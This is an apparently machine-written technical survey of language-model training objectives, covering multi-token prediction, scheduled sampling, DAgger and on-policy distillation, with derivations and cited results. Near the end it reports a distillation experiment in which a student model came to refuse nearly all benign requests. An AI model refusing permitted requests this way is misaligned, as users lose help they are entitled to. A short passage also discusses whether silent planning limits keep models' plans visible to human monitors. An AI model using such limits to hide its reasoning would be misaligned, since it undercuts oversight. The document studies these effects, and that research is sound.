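Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. When it failed, it was usually because the model couldn't fit even the training data. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it discovered the backward method. On three-digit addition, a small transformer needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse.

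### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction makes a less drastic change. In the usual design, as Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) describe in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, a shared trunk feeds several output heads, each of which predicts a different future token. With k heads, the loss is

L = −Σₜ Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m from 1 to k,

where pₘ is the forecast of head m. The prefix still comes from the data. In the small graph, the second head has to predict 1 when the prefix contains only 7. It can't copy from 5, which it hasn't seen, but it can look up the node before the goal. The first head can then use that result to find 5.

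In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with multi-token prediction and used only the first head to generate answers. On graphs with two five-node arms, adding one extra head raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used.

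Blocking the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues tested binary trees, which branch at every step, so copying never reveals the next node. Models gradually learned this task with ordinary training, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models. It also helped on two problems that require working out most of the solution before writing the first token. With seven heads, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target.

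Their explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two arms of three nodes each. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start node, and the model has to name the node between them:

1. The second head must predict the goal. In the simplified model, this head reads only the first layer's output, so its loss trains that layer directly.
2. The goal is always one position back in the prompt, so the first layer learns to look one position back.
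3. The same habit is useful in the list of edges, where the token just before the goal is the node that leads to it.
4. The second layer then only has to learn to find the goal in the list and retrieve what the first layer stored there.

In ordinary training, the first layer's gradient passes through a second layer that is still untrained and averages over all positions. The correct answer appears somewhere in the list of edges but never one position back from the end. The gradient therefore pushes the first layer away from the behavior the task requires.

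The proof shows how such a failure can arise, but not that it happens in full-sized models. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect ordinary models to learn three-node arms easily, because finding the answer takes a single lookup from the goal. Huang and colleagues did find similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on five-node arms.

### How much depends on the puzzle's design

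The strongest challenge to the original claim comes from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Frydenlund first confirmed that small transformers fail the puzzle with as few as nine nodes, even with newly generated examples throughout training. Several small changes then made it learnable on small graphs:

- hiding some of the path's nodes in the prefix, or replacing them with random ones
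- listing the edges of each arm in path order, though still interleaved with those of other arms
- choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm instead of always at its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on suitably shaped trees and testing on stars.

All of these changes still use next-token prediction with ordinary or lightly corrupted prefixes. Varying the goal or the length leaves the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone does not make the task unlearnable. Frydenlund argues that the changes help by supplying easier versions of the problem. A model that has learned to trace back two steps can build on that to trace back three, but the original puzzle contains only the hardest version.

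A further experiment suggests that choosing between arms isn't the real difficulty. Frydenlund asked models to match the first node of each arm with its last node before writing the path. Matching the nodes only requires following each arm from one end to the other, yet models learned the task in just 4 of 80 runs.

Frydenlund concludes that the problem is unlikely to be as serious in complex tasks. This is plausible, because natural text contains easy and hard versions of many problems. But the experiments used only artificial graphs, and the changes worked less well as the graphs grew. Bachmann and Nagarajan's opposite conjecture, that teacher-forced models will struggle to plan the plots of stories, is also untested.

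The order in which a model writes the tokens also matters. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared autoregressive transformers with diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. The autoregressive models could learn the puzzle, but the number of examples they needed rose much faster with graph size than it did for the diffusion models, which filled in the path from the goal backwards. The two kinds of model needed similar numbers of examples when both had to write the reversed path, or only the first choice.

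Trainin and colleagues also trained their models to predict the text describing the graph, and autoregressive models needed far more examples without this training. Bachmann and Nagarajan had trained their models to predict only the path. This difference is another reason not to treat Bachmann and Nagarajan's result as a fixed limit on next-token prediction.

### Written reasoning and the limits of silent planning

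Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can plan without writing anything down. They trained each model on arms of a single length and scored only the first choice, so there were no later nodes to copy. A small transformer learned arms with three nodes after the start, but not arms with four. This fits the earlier failures, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four.

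Larger models did only slightly better. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved arms of up to five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off. Models trained on arms of five could sometimes solve arms of up to eight, although models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight never did better than chance. So the models could carry out a longer calculation than they could learn from the final answer alone.

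When training examples included a written trace back from the goal, models solved arms of length twenty after only 20 updates. Each step of the trace is a simple next-token prediction, and the model can read the earlier steps. This remedy is more reliable than teacherless training when examples can include such reasoning, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as story-writing, where the intermediate steps are less clear.

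### Results on ordinary text

Many leading models now use multi-token prediction in pretraining. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. One motive is better planning. Another is faster generation, because the extra heads can draft several tokens with little compute for the main head to check.

The gains in ability are much smaller than on star graphs. Teoh trained models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters with and without three extra heads. Standard multi-token prediction worsened perplexity at every size, from 10.57 to 10.89 for the largest model, and average accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed. After further training on code, the largest model with extra heads solved 40.9% of the 164 HumanEval programming problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.0% without them, a difference of three problems.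 Results on two mathematics tests were mixed.

Part of the reason may be noise. Let p be an extra head's forecast of a token, q the model's ordinary forecast of the same token once it has seen everything before it, and x the token that actually appears, written as a vector with a single 1. If W is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, the gradient at the extra head's hidden state is

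Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x).

The p − q term pulls the early forecast towards the better-informed one. The q − x term depends on the token that happened to appear in the text. It made up about 80% of the gradient reaching the trunk and had a signal-to-noise ratio roughly four times lower. Removing the q − x term improved the largest model's perplexity to 10.74 and its HumanEval score to 43.9%.

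This noise mostly disappears on a star graph, because the prompt fully determines every later node. Success on star graphs is therefore a poor guide to how much multi-token prediction will help with ordinary text, where many continuations are possible.

### More foresight without credit for steering

Multi-token prediction makes a model less myopic in one sense, because it trains the hidden state at each position to predict tokens further ahead. Teoh's perplexity results suggest that the shared layers may lose some next-token accuracy as a result. But multi-token prediction doesn't train the model to make later tokens easier to predict.

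In the earlier two-token example, a second head that predicts the second token from an empty prefix does best by giving *c* its true frequency, 0.6. Raising the first head's probability of *a* would not make *c* more common in the data, so training still does not account for the consequences of the model's outputs.

Teacherless training has the same property, since the model's answer never enters its input. Random replacements in the prefix also have it, because they don't depend on what the model would have written. Written reasoning has it too, as long as the reasoning comes from the training data.

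More foresight could still matter for safety. Xu and colleagues argue that if models can't plan far ahead silently, they have to write down complex plans, where people can monitor them. Their own training runs used only the ordinary next-token loss, so the limits they found may not apply to models trained to predict several tokens ahead.

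## Scheduled sampling and what it optimises

Multi-token prediction does not address exposure bias, since every prefix still comes from the data. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces some prefix tokens with the model's own during training. The targets stay the same, so the model is trained to predict the next token of the original text even when the prefix no longer matches that text. As a result, the model learns wrong probabilities unless that token is correct whatever came before it.

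### The algorithm

Training on a sequence y₁, …, yₙ goes through the positions in order:

1. The model computes its probabilities for position t from the current prefix.
2. The loss at this position is −log of the probability it gave to the data's token, yₜ.
3. The software draws a token ŷₜ from the model's probabilities, or takes the most probable one.
4. It flips a biased coin. With probability ε it appends the true token yₜ to the prefix, and otherwise it appends ŷₜ.

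If ỹ stands for the resulting mixture of tokens, the loss for the sequence is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁; θ).

Setting ε to 1 gives teacher forcing, and setting it to 0 makes every prefix the model's own. Because an untrained model produces nearly random tokens, ε starts high and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules, where i counts the mini-batches (the small groups of examples behind each parameter update):

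- linear: εᵢ = max(ε_min, k − ci), where ε_min is a floor
- exponential: εᵢ = kⁱ, with k below 1
- inverse sigmoid: εᵢ = k / (k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1.

With constants that bring ε to about 0.5 after 7,000 mini-batches, they compare as follows:

| Mini-batches | Linear (1 − i/14,000) | Exponential (k = 0.9999) | Inverse sigmoid (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
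| 7,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 14,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The inverse sigmoid, which the group used for captioning and parsing, stays close to teacher forcing for longer and then drops quickly.

Bengio and colleagues did not backpropagate through the sampling decision and left that for future work. The model therefore receives its own tokens as inputs during training, but no gradient flows from later losses back through those tokens to the predictions that produced them. The group suspected that this omission was why its speech models got worse on validation data after about nine passes through the training set.

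### The first results

On image captioning, scheduled sampling beat teacher forcing on three measures of overlap with human-written captions:

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, uniformly random tokens | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own tokens | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

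The group also won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge with the method. But feeding in random tokens instead of the model's own, which gives no information about the model's mistakes, produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU-4 and half of that in CIDEr. Some of the benefit was therefore ordinary regularisation, as Schmidt later suspected of such remedies in general. Choosing between the true tokens and the model's own once per sequence, instead of once per token, did as badly as always using the model's own.

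Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score on parsing, which combines precision and recall, from 86.54 to 88.08. Adding dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network, raised it to 88.68. Because the training set had only 40,000 sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced exposure bias or overfitting.

The speech experiment is more informative because it measured errors with both kinds of prefix. The model labelled each short slice of a recording with a speech sound, using the recording and the labels for earlier slices.

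| Training | ε, start to end | Error with true earlier labels | Error with its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 1 to 1 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own labels | 0 to 0 | 34.6% | 35.8% |

Neighbouring slices of audio usually share a label, so the teacher-forced model could do well by relying on the previous label and neglecting the sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, the model that was always given its own previous predictions during training effectively ignored them and used the sound instead. Giving this model the true earlier labels therefore barely helped, but it made far fewer errors than the teacher-forced model when both were given their own predictions.

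### Huszár's proof

There is also a mathematical reason to expect scheduled sampling to produce a model that ignores its earlier outputs. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that minimising its loss does not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

The proof needs only two symbols. If the coin keeps the true first symbol, the loss on the second is the usual one. If the coin replaces it with a draw from the model, the second symbol in the data still serves as the target, although it followed a different first symbol. The draw carries no information about which symbol that was, so the best prediction is the overall frequency of each second symbol. With P for the data's distribution and Q for the model's, the objective is, up to a constant,

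KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ε E_{z∼P} KL[P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)] + (1 − ε) E_{z∼Q} KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z)].

The true distribution makes every term zero except the one with the factor 1 − ε, which is zero only if the second symbol is independent of the first.

In the earlier two-token example, *a* comes first 60% of the time and *c* always follows it, while *d* or *e* follows *b*. Suppose the model has learned the right probabilities for the first token and draws *b*. The training sequence still begins with *a* 60% of the time, so the target is *c* in 60% of these cases, even though *c* never follows *b* in the data. At ε = 0.5, the best predictions average the right answer with the overall frequency of *c*:

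q(c|a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

q(c|b) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| ε | Probability of *c* after *a* | Probability of *c* after *b* | Generated pairs that never occur in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 48% |

At ε = 0, the model matches the token frequencies at each position and ignores the prefix. Huszár compares this to a recurrent network that uses its hidden state only to count positions.

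Letting the loss on the second token also change the probability of drawing *a* would not fix this. At ε = 0.5, that probability would rise from 0.60 to about 0.61. The model would still expect *c* after *b* about 30% of the time, because it would be trained on targets that do not match their prefixes.

Lamb and colleagues accept the proof but point out that scheduled sampling did make generated sequences more robust, which suggests that teacher forcing needs some correction. They note that short stretches of self-generated tokens and a gradual schedule reduce the mismatch. Huszár guesses that the captioning models improved because training stopped before it converged. If so, the method works partly because of the schedule and the stopping point, and training for longer at a low ε could undo the gains.

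### When the original target still fits

The objection doesn't apply when the data's next token is correct whatever the prefix. In the speech task, the right label depends on the sound in that slice, so a wrong earlier label doesn't change it. In a caption, the right next word depends on the words before it. If the reference is "The dog barked loudly" and the model has written "The brown", scheduled sampling teaches it to continue with "barked", the reference's third word.

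Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same flaw in models that predict an environment's next state. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and then stays as it landed. A perfect model simulates its own toss, which differs from the real one half the time. When the model's coin lands tails and the real one lands heads, the model correctly predicts that its coin will stay tails, but training penalises this prediction because the real coin shows heads. In a deterministic environment, with actions fixed in advance, a perfect model always matches the real states. Talvitie proves that, under these conditions, a model's error when predicting from its own predicted states gives a tighter bound on planning performance than its error when predicting from real states.

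The idea therefore suits physical systems, and researchers had applied it to them before scheduled sampling appeared. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) presented a method called Data as Demonstrator. It runs a trained model forward from the start of a recorded trajectory, pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, adds these pairs to the training set and trains again. Like scheduled sampling, it uses the continuation in the data as the correction. In Venkatraman (2017), a thesis that develops the method, it reduced multi-step error by 45% on a simulated pendulum and 43% on a helicopter, compared with one-step training. The improvement was only 2.6% on video of a wind farm, where the motion is so repetitive that one-step training already captured most of it.

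In an experiment with a toy slot car, the standard fitting method produced a linear model that could multiply an error by up to 1.0122 at each step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, reduced this maximum factor to 0.9986, so errors shrank. The prediction error at 300 steps fell from 0.541 to 0.029.

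Data as Demonstrator's performance guarantee is only relative to the best loss any available model could achieve on the predicted states. According to the thesis, the method may fail if the added examples give conflicting targets for similar inputs. The added examples conflict in this way in the two-token example, so the guarantee would not rule out a model that writes *c* after *b*.

Recent work still applies scheduled sampling to physical simulation. *SMORE* (2026) uses it for systems governed by differential equations, and *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses it to train a transformer that imitates a reactor simulator. The transformer's own prediction replaces only the most recent input, with a probability that rises to 0.5, and a stop-gradient prevents backpropagation through that prediction.

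Determinism does not explain every result. Training only on the model's own tokens often produced invalid parse trees, even though a sentence usually has one correct parse. This is likely because the model's prefixes are nearly random early in training, a problem that a schedule avoids.

### Worse predictions after correct prefixes

Translation lies between captioning and speech, since the source sentence limits what can come next without determining it. In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2021) tested whether models trained with scheduled sampling ignore their prefixes, using a method that estimates how much the source sentence and the prefix each contribute to a prediction. As a translation got longer, teacher-forced models relied less on the source and more on the prefix. Models trained with scheduled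 sampling shifted less, which supports a weaker version of Huszár's prediction.

Korakakis and Vlachos consider this a benefit in translation, because the prefix may contain mistakes while the source remains correct. But they also found a cost when they supplied correct prefixes. These are the BLEU scores for German–English:

| Model | Training | After its own prefixes | After correct prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
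| Recurrent network | Teacher forcing | 26.72 | 28.67 |
| Recurrent network | Scheduled sampling | 27.35 | 23.59 |
| Transformer | Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Transformer | Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Scheduled sampling raised the transformer's score by 0.57 points in normal use but lowered it by 6.12 points when the model continued from correct prefixes. That could make it a poor choice for applications where people write or correct part of the output and the model continues from it.

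Korakakis and Vlachos attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites earlier skills. Huszár's proof suggests a further cause. Even without forgetting, the two-token model at ε = 0.5 gives *c* a probability of only 0.8 after *a*, because its input does not show whether *a* came from the data.

Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, starts from a teacher-forced model with parameters θ* and adds a penalty to the loss:

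λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)².

Fⱼ estimates how much parameter j matters for predictions after correct prefixes, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Adding the penalty raised the transformer's normal score to 35.19 and also improved scores on three other language pairs. The penalty would help whichever explanation is right, since it keeps the model near the teacher-forced solution. A developer who uses scheduled sampling should measure performance after both kinds of prefix, because this loss doesn't show up in the score from normal use.

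### Faster versions for transformers

The original algorithm draws tokens one at a time, so transformers can no longer train on all positions in parallel. The usual solution, which *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes, runs the model twice. The first pass uses true prefixes to predict a token at every position, without computing gradients. The second pass takes a mixture of these predictions and the true tokens as input and computes the loss.

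This is only an approximation. In "The dog barked loudly", the first pass predicts the third word from "The dog", even if the mixture then replaces "dog" with "cat". The model therefore trains on isolated mistakes, but not on mistakes that follow from earlier ones.

In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) repeat the prediction and mixing steps to reduce this problem. They prove that if the mixture contains only model tokens, and there are at least as many passes as tokens in the sequence, the prefix has the same distribution as free-running text. On a dialogue task, teacher forcing ran at 47 training steps per second, the one-pass version at 35 and the original algorithm at 0.13.

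| Share of model tokens, one pass | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|
| 0% (teacher forcing) | 14.11 |
| 25% | 14.13 |
| 50% | 14.55 |
| 75% | 14.06 |
| 100% | 5.63 |

Ten passes also scored 14.55 on average, so closer imitation of free-running text brought no measurable benefit here. On summarisation, the effect depended on the model and the search method. A smaller transformer with greedy decoding improved from 20.18 to 22.09 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, while a larger one with beam search fell from 30.98 to 30.35. The method may therefore not help a model that already generates well.

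Other versions change how they substitute tokens. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) varies the probability of substitution with a token's position in the output, and *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) varies it with the model's confidence. *GenTSE* (2025), a system for isolating one person's voice in a recording, takes the substituted tokens from a frozen copy of the model, so the inputs don't change while training continues. None of these changes makes the original target fit a prefix that has diverged from it.

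### The reverse KL divergence

Huszár argues that researchers had misdiagnosed the problem. Maximum likelihood minimises KL[P ‖ Q], which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data. It penalises nonsense only indirectly, because probability spent on nonsense is unavailable for real text. People who judge generated text do the opposite, since they notice bad samples but can't easily see which good ones the model never produces. Huszár therefore proposes the reverse divergence as an ideal:

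KL[Q ‖ P] = −E_{x∼Q} log P(x) + E_{x∼Q} log Q(x).

The part with log P rewards samples that would be probable as real text, and the part with log Q rewards variety.

Both divergences are zero only when the model matches the data exactly, so the choice between them matters for imperfect models. In the earlier example, 99% of texts consisted of 100 *a*'s and 1% of 100 *b*'s, and the model could only draw each token independently. The maximum-likelihood model wrote mixed texts 63% of the time. The reverse divergence is infinite for any model that can write a mixed text, so minimising it gives a model that always writes 100 *a*'s, which avoids nonsense but never produces the rarer text.

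This diagnosis explains odd generated text without assuming that unfamiliar prefixes cause it. It does not give a practical method by itself, because computing log P(x) for the model's own text requires knowing the true distribution P. Huszár suggested an approximation that trains a second network to distinguish real from generated samples. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model's probabilities in place of P.

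### DAgger: new targets from an expert

If someone can say what should follow the model's own prefix, the targets no longer have to come from the original sequence. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does this for systems that learn from an expert. Ross and colleagues published it in 2011, four years before scheduled sampling:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, with the expert optionally taking over at random for a share β of the steps.
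3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every situation that came up.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.
5. Keep the version that performs best on validation data.

Like ε in scheduled sampling, β can start at 1 and shrink, but the targets differ. If a model in the two-token example writes *b*, the expert gives *d* or *e* as the next token, so the model isn't trained to predict *c* after *b*.

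Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not improve ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added those situations to the training data, along with the actions the expert would take to get unstuck.

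"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" also tests DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter. Accuracy was 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter as input and 85.5% with DAgger. The correct letter depends on the image, whatever the model guessed before it, so the expert's answer is the original label. In such tasks, DAgger and scheduled sampling use the same targets.

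In theory, DAgger reduces the worst-case growth of compounding errors from quadratic to linear, provided that the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. The proof assumes a kind of loss that deep networks generally do not have. It also assumes that the expert is available throughout training, which is often unrealistic. Venkatraman gives the example of a pendulum on a string, where a model may predict a position that the string makes impossible. No experiment could show what happens after that position, so Data as Demonstrator reuses the recorded states.

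DAgger does not credit a model's choice for what followed it. The model can still learn far-sighted behaviour if the expert it copies chose its answers for their consequences. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that simulated the results of its actions, so a model that copies it will learn to act as though it had looked ahead.

### Use with large language models

Scheduled sampling never became standard for large language models. In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to the overhead of switching between training and generation at every step across many processors. Their batch version prepares the mixed prefixes for a whole round of training in advance. It uses the model's own token only 20% of the time and adds the ordinary teacher-forced loss, so it stays much closer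 to teacher forcing than a schedule that lowers ε to zero.

They propose a second method that changes the targets, much as DAgger does. The model answers a question by itself. It then sees the reference answer and, at each position of its own attempt, predicts what the next token should have been. Training teaches the model to make these corrections without the reference, and skips positions where the correction matches the original token. In one example, the model calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. The correction replaced the second 4 with a 2, giving the right answer of 482,000.

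| Training | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH, competition problems | AlpacaEval 2.0, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 56.8% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Batch scheduled sampling | 60.2% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Corrected targets | 59.4% | 13.8% | 10.4% |

The mathematics columns show accuracy, and the AlpacaEval column shows the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. All the models had 7 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because Cen and colleagues used them to train the teacher-forced model further.

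The fixed targets did slightly better on mathematics, where the reference solution limits what can come next, while the corrected targets did better on open-ended questions. Huszár's argument would predict this, although the differences are small. Cen and colleagues then trained the general-question models further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Batch scheduled sampling lost its advantage, scoring 13.9% against 14.1% for the model that started from teacher forcing. The model with corrected targets kept its lead, at 15.9%.

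## Distillation on the student's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, a small model, the student, writes a response. A stronger model, the teacher, computes next-token probabilities after every prefix of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in scheduled sampling, the student is trained on prefixes it wrote, but here the targets fit those prefixes.

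In the two-token example, scheduled sampling trained the model to predict *c* after *b*, which never happens in the data. Given a prefix containing *b*, a teacher that has learned the data assigns *d* and *e* a probability of 0.5 each, so Huszár's objection no longer applies. The teacher has the same role as the expert in DAgger. It can score a whole response in one pass, and at each position it can supply a probability for every possible next token instead of a single answer.

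Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, call their version generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD. Each training step uses the student's own responses with probability λ and responses from a fixed dataset otherwise. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary, teacher-forced distillation, and setting it to 1 makes training fully on-policy. The loss is the divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions, averaged over positions.

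### Two gradients from one divergence

Write p for the student and p_T for the teacher, and define the mismatch at position t as

dₜ = log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_T(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reverse KL divergence over whole responses is

KL[p ‖ p_T] = E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ],

where the average is over responses that the student writes. As with the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the fixed-sample term of the gradient is zero. Mismatches from before position t average out of the sampling term, which leaves

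∇KL = E[Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | …) × dₜ] + E[Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | …) × (dₜ₊₁ + … + dₙ)].

The sum with dₜ alone is the gradient of the ordinary divergence at each prefix, with the prefix held fixed, as Li, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs*. To see this, average over the next token v at one prefix:

Σᵥ p(v) × (∇p(v) / p(v)) × log(p(v) / p_T(v)) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) × log(p(v) / p_T(v)).

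Differentiating Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / p_T(v)) gives the same expression plus Σᵥ ∇p(v), which is zero.

The per-token version of on-policy distillation uses only this part, so it is consequence-blind. The full version adds the sum from dₜ₊₁ to dₙ, which is the output route.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the per-token reverse KL on student text, summed over a response, has the same expected value as the sequence-level divergence. The two differ only in their gradients, so a loss curve cannot show which version a developer used.

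Nor does it help to know that the software runs reinforcement-learning code. Storing both models' full distributions for a long response takes a lot of memory, so developers often score only the token that the student drew, using −dₜ as its reward. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this gives an unbiased estimate of the per-token gradient and a biased one of the sequence-level gradient. One has to check whether the weight on token t includes later mismatches. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, write the weight as

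dₜ + γdₜ₊₁ + γ²dₜ₊₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is 0 for the per-token version and 1 for the full one.

### Avoiding prefixes that the student handles badly

Suppose the teacher gives *a* a probability of 0.6 as the first token and *b* 0.4. The student can match the teacher perfectly after *a*. After *b* it lacks the capacity to do so, and 0.5 nats of divergence remain whatever it learns. If q is the student's probability of *a*, the total divergence is

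q ln(q / 0.6) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.4) + 0.5(1 − q).

The per-token version does not credit the first token for the last part, so q settles at 0.60. The full version minimises the whole expression, which gives

q = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e^−0.5) ≈ 0.71.

| Version | q | Divergence at the first token | Expected divergence afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 0.600 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
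| Full | 0.712 | 0.027 | 0.144 | 0.171 |

The student trained with the full version matches the teacher's first-token probabilities less closely, but it less often picks a token that leads to later divergence from the teacher. If the 0.5 nats came after *a* instead, q would fall to about 0.48, and the student would give slightly more probability to the token that is less likely under the teacher.

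Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that, in general, the full gradient at any prefix equals the per-token gradient towards an altered teacher. This teacher's probability for each token is the original teacher's probability multiplied by e^−D and rescaled, where D is the divergence that the current student would accumulate after that token. They call this effect a future agreement bias.

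This differs from the tilt in the earlier two-token example, where credit favoured *a* because the text after it was easier to predict. Here, text is not penalised just for being unpredictable. A student that gives *d* and *e* equal probability after *b*, as the teacher does, has no divergence from it there. The full version steers the student towards text on which the two models agree.

If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both versions have the same optimum, but the bias can still harm training before the student reaches it. Strauss and colleagues show this with a task in which the student must walk down a binary tree to its leftmost leaf. The teacher almost always goes left, but it chooses at random if the first step was to the right. An untrained student also chooses at random, so it already matches the teacher perfectly in the right half of the tree.

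In their experiment, the tree had 15 levels and the teacher chose wrongly with probability 0.0001. A student choosing at random would accumulate about 55 nats of divergence after a correct first step, which outweighs the roughly 9 nats from the teacher's 9,999-to-1 preference for that step. A small transformer trained with the full version first learned to take the wrong first step, and corrected this only after it had learned the later steps. With the per-token version, it learned the correct path quickly. For an idealised student, the number of updates that the full version needs grows at least exponentially with the square of the depth.

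The same thing happened in safety training. Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student trained with the full version refused nearly all the benign requests, while per-token training moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions have little room to differ, whereas a helpful answer has hundreds of tokens on which they can differ. The student learned to refuse without any explicit reward for refusing, because a refusal led to text that was easy for it to get right.

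The bias can also help when a problem has several good solutions and the student can follow one much better than the others. In that case, the full version finds that solution sooner. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this on an arithmetic task.

Giving the student more capacity doesn't remove the effect when there are several teachers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the best possible student for a weighted combination of teachers under the sequence-level reverse KL. This student's probability for a token depends on the teachers' probabilities for that token and on a value computed from all possible continuations. The value is highest where the teachers agree about what follows, so even a perfect student favours those continuations.

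### Which version the main methods use

| Method | Credit for later divergence | How one can tell |
|---|---|---|
| GKD | None | No gradient passes through the student's sampling |
| MiniLLM | Yes, scaled down | Each token's weight includes the average of later mismatches |
| Thinking Machines recipe | None | The discount factor is zero |

Agarwal and colleagues do not backpropagate through the student's sampling, which they say keeps training stable and efficient. They also describe combining GKD with a reward for the finished text. In that combination, the gradient accounts for how changes in the student's sampling affect the reward, but still not for how they affect the divergence.

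*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the sequence-level reverse KL and keeps both parts of its gradient. Without modifications, the method led students to give empty responses and to produce repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Both problems would be expected from a bias toward future agreement, since an empty response leaves no tokens on which the student and teacher can disagree, and both models tend to continue a repetition.

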